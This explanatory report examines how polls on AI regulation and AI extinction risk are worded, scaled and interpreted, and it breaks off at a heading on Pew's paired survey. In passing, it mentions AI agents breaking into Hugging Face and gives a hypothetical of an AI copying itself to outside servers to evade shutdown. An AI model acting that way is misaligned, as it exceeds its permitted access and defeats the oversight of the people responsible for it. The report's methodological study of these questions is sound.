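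One of the institute's agree-or-disagree statements combined the claim that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI as it became more powerful with the claim that Congress should ensure this risk was addressed. Someone who considered the risk small but wanted Congress to look into it had no accurate answer. Although 84% agreed, their answers don't show which claim they had in mind.

In the poll's questions on data centres, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. Asked to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with "AI guardrails", support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. The institute took this to mean that voters mainly object to data centres without rules.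 But the guardrails could include retraining for workers as well as safety requirements, so some respondents may have chosen them out of concern for jobs.

### The Blue Rose poll

The Democratic pollster Blue Rose Research tested AI as a campaign issue in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which combines several large online surveys from December 2025 to March 2026. In one survey, 6,594 people chose between two priorities for the government. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited tech companies' profits, got 58%. Incentives for companies to keep innovating and outcompete other countries, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs", got 20%.

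The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-technology think tank in Washington, called this a false choice in *Polling as Propaganda*. The criticism is reasonable. Both options had a downside, but lower profits for tech companies trouble most people much less than lost jobs do. The question also presented helping workers and encouraging innovation as alternatives, when a government could do both.

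ITIF's other complaints are less convincing. It accused Blue Rose of priming respondents by presenting the economy as "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. That phrase comes from a December survey in which people could instead say that things were mostly fair. The question on workers comes from a different survey in March. The report presents the "rigged" phrase first, but that doesn't mean respondents saw it before answering the question on workers.

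ITIF also objected that Blue Rose emphasised the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and buried a near tie between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future development. Both results appear on the same slide, which also shows that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, a result ITIF doesn't mention.

The last slide supports ITIF's description of the report as a Democratic messaging document. Blue Rose measured how much each of more than 1,000 videos raised support for Democrats, and its example script includes the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this number has no credible basis. The slide shows why Blue Rose chose questions about workers and profits, but it doesn't invalidate the answers. The answers have little bearing on frontier AI safety because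 almost none of the questions were about it.

### Varying the rules at random

A pollster who tests a single description can't tell which part of it people liked. In a conjoint experiment, researchers build many versions of a proposal by combining features at random, then ask people to choose between them. Because the combinations are random, the researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the probability that people pick a proposal.

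Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each of the eight possible plans for regulating AI put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. A respondent might have to choose between a national plan that put safety first and left companies in charge, and an international plan that put innovation first and left governments in charge. The questions concerned AI in the workplace, policing and war, and respondents received a balanced account of benefits and risks before each topic.

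People chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. These averages understate how often people chose safety over innovation when a pair offered both, because in some pairs the two plans had the same objective. If Lundgren and Tallberg drew each plan's features independently, half the pairs were like this, and people chose the safety plan in about 62% of the others.

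Even that is well below the roughly 80% who choose safety in American polls that mention nothing else. Part of the difference must come from the other six countries. But people in the experiment also had to consider two more features, and some may have accepted a plan for innovation because they liked who would run it. Both options were forms of regulation, whereas in Gallup's poll the alternative to safety was fewer rules.

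The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans also preferred government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Across the seven countries combined, even plans with the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so choosing one plan didn't necessarily mean rejecting the other.

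Random assignment keeps researchers from favouring one plan, but they still choose which features to include and how to word them. "Safety" and "innovation" are attractive labels, and no plan stated the drawbacks of either. Lundgren and Tallberg also recruited through a commercial survey company, using quotas for age, gender and education, so their samples could share the biases of other online panels. A similar experiment on a bill such as SB 1047 could vary the cost threshold, the size of the fines, the audits and the regulator to show which provisions voters object to.

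### A checklist for commissioned polls

- Read the full question before the percentage. If the sponsor has released only the result, don't rely on it yet.
- Compare the description with the bill. Check who would have to comply, what they would have to do and what they would pay, and make sure the pollster described the current draft.
- Look for both sides' arguments, and ask whether each side would accept the version given.
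- Read the earlier questions, especially any that mention jobs, disasters or foreign rivals.
- Check which answers people could choose. "Not sure" can lower both support and opposition, and a ban looks more popular when the only alternative is no rules.
- Check that the headline matches the answers and the population. "Until proven safe" and "never" are different positions, and a national sample can't show what Californians think.
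- Find a poll from the other side, or one that both sides wrote.

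## How polls ask about catastrophe and extinction

In a six-day Ipsos poll for Reuters that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of American registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post between 9 and 13 October, and 33% said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reports. The polls were only days apart, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap.

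### "Could" and "high risk"

Respondents to the Reuters poll could agree that AI "could" put humanity at risk even if they thought the chance was only one in a thousand. ABC's 33% includes only people who called the risk high. If the two samples held similar views, about three in ten Americans think a disaster could happen but don't consider the risk high.

In another September poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great a risk AI posed to humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. From the same poll, a journalist could report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans feared extinction, depending on which answers they counted. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* quoted the 63%,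 which is close to the Reuters figure, while the 37% is close to ABC's.

The two October polls also described different outcomes. "Risk the future of humankind" is vaguer than "human extinction", and someone who expects AI to leave people alive but powerless could agree with it. The Reuters question also included a cause, AI getting out of control. AI researchers gave higher estimates when AI Impacts mentioned loss of control, and the public may react the same way.

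The difference between voters and adults probably matters much less. When Ipsos asked all adults the Reuters question in August 2025, 58% agreed, according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*. CNA reports that the share among registered voters that August was roughly the same as the 62% in October 2026. Asking all adults instead of voters might therefore have narrowed the 29-point gap by about four points.

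Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers. ABC's respondents rated several risks, and far fewer saw a high risk of extinction than of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%). Extinction may have seemed remote by comparison, and people may have used "high risk" only for harms they expected soon.

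The Reuters polls cover many subjects. In a June poll from the same series, Ipsos (2026) first asked about voter registration and President Trump's performance. It later asked whether the government was hiding information about the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein, and whether the Epstein files had lowered people's trust in political and business leaders. If similar questions came before the AI question in October, they might have made respondents more suspicious of the people developing AI. Ipsos held back several of the June questions for later release, so readers of the published results couldn't check everything respondents had seen.

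Only a split-sample experiment could show how much each of these differences contributed. The difference between "could" and "high risk" probably contributed the most, because a similar difference within the Politico poll moved the result by 26 points with the same respondents and the same question.

### Five kinds of question

Pollsters have asked about AI and the end of humanity in at least five ways, and the table gives an example of each. The example on priorities comes from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the project updated until January 2024. The example on causes comes from YouGov (2025).

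| What the question measures | What respondents considered | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 62% of voters said it could |
| Worry | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Likelihood in words | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
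| Priority | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | YouGov, June 2023 | 55% agreed, 18% disagreed |
| Likeliest cause | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% included AI, 55% nuclear war |

These percentages could all describe the same population, because a person might believe that AI could end humanity, feel somewhat concerned about it, call the risk moderate, want governments to make it a priority, and still name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as more likely causes of extinction.

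The question about priorities used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. People can agree with it without thinking extinction is likely, since a small chance of everyone dying could justify a global effort. The statement also assumes there is a risk to reduce and doesn't mention any drawbacks of reducing it.

Pollsters got different results that summer even when they used the same sentence. AI Impacts lists agreement of 55% in YouGov's poll, 59% in one by the research group Rethink Priorities, and 70% in a poll of voters by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov. In the poll of voters, 11% disagreed, compared with 26% in Rethink Priorities' poll. The samples, the answer options or the surrounding questions must have affected the results. Rethink Priorities also asked whether people "supported" the statement, and 58% did, so changing the verb seems to have made little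 difference.

### Worry and likelihood

Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person who says they are concerned about AI ending the human race may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. One of these can easily be true without the others. For example, a parent may worry about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens. Someone else may think extinction quite likely but a century away and beyond their control, and never feel anxious about it.

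A March 2023 survey by Public First, also listed by AI Impacts, asked separately about worry and risk, presenting seven possible dangers over the next 50 years. AI worried 56% of respondents, but 28% thought there was a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of human civilisation. Some people who worried about AI but didn't see this as a real risk may have had lesser harms in mind, while others may have worried about a collapse they considered unlikely.

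The September Quinnipiac University Poll made it easy to express concern. It asked respondents how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", so even those who thought this was only a possibility could say they were concerned. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% who expressed concern may therefore have pictured a terrorist or a hostile government rather than AI escaping human control. That is still a catastrophic risk, but requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models would do little about it if, for example, the attackers had their own copy.

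Rethink Priorities measured worry more directly in April 2023 by asking Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so even fewer people can have been worrying that much about extinction. Worry was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. This may be because losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and easier to prepare for.

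The answer scale can also change the result. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46% of adults were concerned about AI causing human extinction (18% very concerned and 28% somewhat). AI Impacts reports that three months later, 76% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. But that poll's only options were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned, so a voter with a slight concern would probably have chosen "somewhat". For the same reason, comparing YouGov's 46% in 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 can't show that concern has grown.

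### When "likely" has no deadline

Asking how likely extinction is avoids the ambiguity of "concerned", but people can still interpret the answers differently. One person might take "moderate risk" to mean 5% and another 40%.

Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. In April 2023, YouGov asked about extinction from AI without giving a time frame, and 44% of respondents called it likely (17% very likely and 27% somewhat likely). In the same month, Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 and the next 50 years. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely".

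YouGov's question set no deadline, which probably explains part of the gap between its 44% and Rethink Priorities' 22%, since a person thinking about the next thousand years can reasonably give a higher answer. The scales also differed, and "somewhat likely" may sound weaker than "moderately likely". But Rethink Priorities used the same answer options for both of its periods, so the longer period is the obvious explanation for the rise from 9% to 22%.

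People might also hide their true views for fear of looking foolish. Rethink Priorities tried to check this by asking respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents could have been reluctant to admit their fears or could have overestimated other people's, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

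Questions about a "catastrophe" draw even higher numbers, partly because the word covers much more than extinction. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 28% of voters thought it extremely likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, for a total of 86%. A respondent could have been thinking of a plane crash or a long power cut. The question also asked how likely it was that AI "could" cause such an event, so someone certain that an accident is possible might answer "extremely likely" without expecting one.

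### The likeliest cause of extinction

In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Climate change came second, and asteroid impacts and pandemics (8%) also ranked above AI. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 people on Prolific, an online platform whose users sign up for studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the American adult population.

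The 4% includes only people who ranked AI first, so many others could have considered it a serious danger. For example, a person who put the chance of extinction at 20% from AI and 25% from nuclear war would have chosen nuclear war. In the same survey, more than five times as many people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years.

A 2017 Morning Consult poll listed by AI Impacts asked almost the same question in a different format, and 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat while 31% disagreed. It seems unlikely that nearly all of those who agreed had changed their minds by the time of Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. Morning Consult's respondents saw a statement about AI alone, which encourages people to agree, whereas Rethink Priorities' respondents saw nuclear war and climate change listed beside AI.

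YouGov asked a comparable question in August 2025, but let its 1,128 respondents choose up to three causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). The rise from 4% to 16% doesn't show that fear of AI quadrupled, because respondents chose about two causes each on average, and AI may be a common second or third choice. Comparing the rankings is more informative. Both surveys listed these five causes, and AI came last of the five each time.

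The question format also affects which party looks more worried. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. But when Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of extinction, an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. In YouGov's poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats included AI among their choices. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change (56% to 12% in YouGov's poll), which leaves fewer of their choices for AI.

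The parties' views may also have changed over time. Daily Maverick (2023) reports that in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In the September 2026 Politico poll, 72% of Democratic-leaning respondents saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% of Republican-leaning respondents. The two more recent polls were taken under a president who supports rapid AI development, which may have made his voters less worried and his opponents more worried.

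### Before and after the summer of 2026

The best evidence of a trend comes from Ipsos, which has repeated several questions for Reuters. The figures for 2023 and 2025 in this table cover all adults:

| Statement about AI | May 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could risk humankind's future | 61% | 58% |
| Will have consequences people can't control | 67% | 67% |
| Is bad for humanity | 52% | 47% |

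None of these fears grew between the two polls, although AI became much more capable and more widely used. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives the August poll a margin of error of 1.5 points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin of error for a change between the two would be about 2 points, so the three-point fall on the first question is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

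Registered voters answered the question on humankind's future almost the same way in August 2025 and October 2026. Between those polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. These events may still have affected voters' views. A voter who thought the chance of disaster was 1% in 2025 and 20% in 2026 could have agreed both times that AI "could" risk humankind's future. Concern could also have fallen and then risen again between the polls.

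Questions about AI in general have not shown a large jump either:

- Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, report that 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023. That rise came before the break-in at Hugging Face.
- The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September 2026, up from 36% in August. The September poll had only 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be due to chance.
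- In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was little different from the result in March.

Jain reported that, shortly before the summer's incidents, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. After the incidents, an ABC poll found that 33% of all adults called it a high risk. The six-point difference can't be attributed to the incidents, because the polls differed in wording and in whom they surveyed.

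Poll results can change even when little has happened between surveys. YouGov asked about concern over extinction twice in April 2023, about a week apart. Both times, 46% were concerned, but the share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%, according to AI Impacts, as fewer people were unsure. YouGov had changed some of its questions for the second survey and polled citizens instead of all adults.

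YouGov calls its question about the most likely causes of extinction a tracking question, meaning one it plans to repeat. The August 2025 results could serve as a baseline from before the incidents if later surveys offer the same list and still allow three choices.

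## Asking people for a probability of catastrophe

Because "likely" and "moderate risk" mean different things to different people, some researchers ask for a percentage, which people interpret more consistently. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both, and compared their interpretations with a standard scheme that assigns a range of numbers to each phrase. Interpretations matched the scheme better when people saw a number, and adding words to the number didn't improve the match further. But the study tested how people interpret probabilities stated by someone else, whereas a survey respondent has to produce one, perhaps for an event they have never thought about.

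### Rounding, "fifty-fifty" and tiny chances

Someone who believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but answers only in multiples of 5 must say either 0% or 5%. *Video in Survey Interviews* found that more respondents rounded at least once when a live interviewer questioned them by video than when they watched a recorded interviewer. Surveys conducted in different ways could therefore produce different estimates from people with the same beliefs. Rounding also makes medians sensitive to small changes, as in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, where a modest shift in the answers doubled the median.

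The answer "50%" is a particular problem. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) concluded that some people use it to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they have no idea. Their paper, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, in which suspiciously many people had answered 50. In two studies of their own, the excess disappeared when respondents chose from stated options instead of supplying any number they liked.

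Researchers can try to prevent this by explaining the scale. Respondents to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey about whether AI could have experiences, first read that 50% meant an event was as likely to happen as not. Such an explanation should help people who misunderstand the scale, but people who have no opinion still need a "don't know" option.

Chances below 1% are harder still. In an experiment described in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 924 people gave the lowest, best and highest percentages for phrases such as "very unlikely". They left the lowest value blank 24% of the time for "very unlikely", but only 11% of the time for "very likely". Some may have meant zero and not bothered to type it. Survey software can add to the difficulty, because a slider that moves in whole percentage points has no setting between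 0% and 1%.

### What five unsure people do to an average

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Ninety-five believe it is 0.1% and say so, while the other five have no idea and answer 50%. The mean is (95 × 0.1% + 5 × 50%) ÷ 100, or about 2.6%. The median is 0.1%. A journalist could write any of these headlines:

| Summary | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
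| Mean | 2.6% | Public sees 1 in 39 chance of AI catastrophe |
| Median | 0.1% | Typical person puts AI risk at one in a thousand |
| Share answering 50% or more | 5% | One in 20 say AI catastrophe is as likely as not |

The arithmetic behind all three headlines is correct, but the five unsure people account for 96% of the mean. The first therefore mostly reflects how many people had no opinion, and the third misrepresents those people. If the five really believed the chance was 50%, the median would hide a disagreement that a government might want to know about. A pollster can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone, and would have to ask people who answer 50% what they meant.

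Forecasting researchers sometimes use the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. This reduces the influence of a few very high answers, and in the example it gives 0.14%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of forecasts by experts and practised forecasters, leaves zeros out of its averages, which avoids this problem but excludes the people who are least worried.

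A median is still useful if five in 100 respondents are confused, but not if 50 are. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. These two figures leave very different impressions, and publishing the full spread of answers avoids having to choose between them.

### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

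The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). In the institute's survey of the public, 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI, according to its report on the tournament.

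In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same group to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also gave them ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians collapsed:

| Extinction by 2100 | Asked as a percentage | Asked as odds, with examples | Size of the fall |
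|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both figures come from the same group of people, so a campaigner could quote the 2% and an opponent the 1 in 30 million. This gap is far larger than any difference between polls elsewhere in the research on AI risk.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the results can't show which mattered more. The format could matter because people mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and elections, where 2% is very small, but see odds in lotteries, where one in a million is normal. The examples may also have had an effect, by suggesting that a sensible answer could be extremely low. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to percentages or odds and show the examples to half of each group.

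In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview from September 2024, the institute's research director described a further round in which the institute removed the lowest examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may have wanted to say "as unlikely as you'll let me". In the second case, readers learn little more from the number than they would have from those words.

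Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. That number is alarming if taken literally, but she apparently meant it as reassurance.

Neither the odds nor the percentages clearly show what people really think. The examples gave people more information when they answered in odds, but they were events with known frequencies, and nobody knows whether the probability of extinction from AI is close to any of theirs. Many people can't express a chance below 1% as a percentage. The sample was also limited to graduates recruited through Prolific.

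The low median is consistent with the ABC poll of October 2026, in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. If a third of a sample gave very high probabilities and everyone else gave tiny ones, the median would be tiny.

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates might change less, because they have more practice with probabilities or have already formed a view. Until someone tests this, the public's results are a reason to be cautious about experts' percentages too.

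### Evidence from floods, avalanches and life expectancy

Research on other risks also finds that the format matters, though usually far less. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than "5 in 100". This might help explain the institute's results, because if 1 in 1,000 sounds more worrying than 0.1%, someone who wants to report a negligible risk has to choose a larger X.

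*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a study in Scotland that asked people to judge the probability of avalanches. In some cases, their estimates were lower on average when they answered "how many out of 100" than when they gave a percentage. This matches the direction of the institute's finding, but the study used a slider with whole numbers, so nobody could have answered one in a million.

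Question format seems to affect answers less when the subject is familiar. *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy* describes a Dutch survey in which people aged 18 to 65 estimated how long they would live and also gave their chances of surviving to various ages. Life expectancy calculated from those chances was about 3.5 years longer than the direct estimates. People have watched relatives grow old, so they can check their answers against that experience.

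Visual aids might help people who struggle with numbers, but there is little evidence on whether they help with very small probabilities. *Touching beliefs* describes a survey that used touchscreens to collect probabilities and began with test questions. For a draw with a 40% chance, the average answer was about 35%, and individual answers varied widely. About 9% of respondents gave inconsistent answers about whether they would go to market in the next two days and in the next two weeks. The test questions included an impossible event and a certain one but no rare one, so they didn't test whether the touchscreen would help people distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

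A logarithmic scale makes more room for small chances, because the step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 is as wide as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. But according to research cited in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, even experts misunderstand such scales, and negative exponents such as 10^−4 are especially confusing. The paper suggests labels like 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 to make it clearer that each level is five times as likely as the one before.

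Researchers can also offer ranges, or bins, as a survey at a Harvard event on AI risk did. In Fischhoff and De Bruin's studies, listing the possible answers eliminated the excess of 50% responses. The designer still has to choose where the bins begin and end. If the lowest is "under 1%", a person who means 1 in 200 will tick the same box as one who means 1 in 20 million. People may also assume that the middle of the list is a normal answer.

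For quantities such as prices or dates, researchers can instead fix the probability and ask for the matching value. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, found this more reliable than asking for the probability of each range of values. A survey could ask by what year the chance of an AI catastrophe will reach 5%, though someone who thinks it never will could not name a year.

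Asking people about a risk in words may sometimes predict their behaviour better than asking for a percentage. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination to this effect, and its survey used a worded scale with seven options for that reason. The survey also asked for a number, to compare people's estimates with the actual risk. A pollster who wants to know how voters will act on their fear of AI might do better with words, but a cost-benefit analysis needs a number.

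### No base rate and no final answer

Statisticians can estimate this year's deaths by lightning from last year's rate, but they have no such base rate for human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take something historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented.

Asteroids are a partial exception. In 2022 the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used craters on the moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. But the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there is no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. Titotal adds that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a useful trend. Even a useful trend would describe existing systems, while the fear is about much more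 capable ones.

Nobody could check a forecast after extinction, and survival would provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first person gave survival a 95% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.05 to 1. About 60 independent risks with the same pair of forecasts would have to pass without disaster before the evidence favoured the second person by 20 to 1.

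Researchers have trouble using payments to encourage accurate forecasts when the outcome may not be known for decades. Karger said it was very hard to make people care about a $10 reward that depended on what happened by 2100.

Vague terms make the estimates harder to compare. "Disempowerment" could mean that machines hold people captive, or that people live comfortably while AI systems make the important decisions. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. He could have given either number if asked for his probability of "doom".

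Even when a question defines catastrophe precisely, people may not apply the definition. In a comment on the plans by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Vasco Grilo noted that the tournament's threshold for extinction was a population of 5,000, a loss of 99.99994% of humanity. He guessed that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive.

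The probability someone gives depends on the time horizon, even if their view of the danger stays the same. A constant chance of 1 in 2,000 each year adds up to 3.6% between 2026 and 2100, and to 39% over 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. These sceptics may disagree with worried experts mainly about timing, which can't be seen from a question that only covers the years up to 2100.

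A question can avoid most of these problems if it asks about something near enough in time. In October 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, researchers asked experts for the probability that the H5N1 virus would become able to spread efficiently between humans within three years. The question, printed in *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, specified that the virus would have to be able to spread through at least two generations of human infection. After three years, anyone could check the forecasts against what had happened.

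### Attempts to get better answers

Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, so the tournament included many questions about related events that would happen sooner, such as how much companies would spend on the largest AI training runs. The organizers hoped that people who did well on these questions would also deserve more trust in their forecasts about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation so far between participants' accuracy on near-term forecasts and their beliefs about existential risk. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

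Superforecasters and experts often gave the same answers about 2030 while disagreeing strongly about 2100, so the outcomes of some near-term questions can't show which group is right. A near-term question helps only if its answer would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and evade shutdown by 2030. They would put the risk of extinction at 10% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%, and it would change substantially either way.

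McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had experts build networks of such questions about AI risk. Breaking a risk into steps can change people's estimates without necessarily improving them. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, describe research in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path that led to it. But in the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave higher estimates when the question named a cause.

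Another method rewards people for predicting what a group of good forecasters will say. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this method, called "reciprocal scoring", for questions that take too long to resolve. Karger described a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions in three groups of 500. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second earned money for being close to the truth, and the third for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

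That is encouraging for questions on which superforecasters have a good record. They have no record on extinction, so the same payment would reward people for guessing superforecasters' opinions, whether or not those opinions were right. It also matters whose views people are paid to predict. Karger expected that people paid to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complex topic might just say 50%.

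Estimates made after a comparison with known risks can be checked when the true figure is known, as it is for lightning or bee stings. Karger tried such a comparison on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first put the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples of rare events don't always push answers down. This was only one person, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method would help on average.

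Karger reported early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part, and he was not sure the finding would last. Researchers could also train people by letting them practise on rare events and showing them the correct figures. Even if either approach works for deaths from lightning, researchers will have to assume that it also works for events with no base rate. Karger suggested moving towards such events gradually, for instance by asking about the chance of dying from lightning in 50 years' time, when last year's figures will be less relevant.

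Surveys may be most useful to legislators if they ask how much a policy would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks a testing law would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.2% has a better reason to support it than someone who puts the chance at 10% with or without the law. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed such questions in 2023. Karger thought people whose estimates differed tenfold might still agree on a policy such as making AI developers liable for harm.

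## Experts and the public asked the same questions

Separate surveys make it hard to tell whether AI researchers are more worried than the public. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, while a third of adults in the October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll called the risk of human extinction high. People would disagree about whether a 10% chance is a high risk, and the researchers answered almost two years earlier. Comparing an open letter with a poll is even less informative, because a list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

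The same people can give different answers when the question changes. The graduates who gave the Forecasting Research Institute a median of 2% for extinction from AI later gave 1 in 30 million, when they answered in odds and saw examples. If experts had answered one version and the public the other, they would have seemed to disagree enormously. Asking both groups the same question means that a gap can't come from a difference in the questions. The groups may still understand the wording differently, and respondents may not be typical of either group.

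### Pew's paired survey

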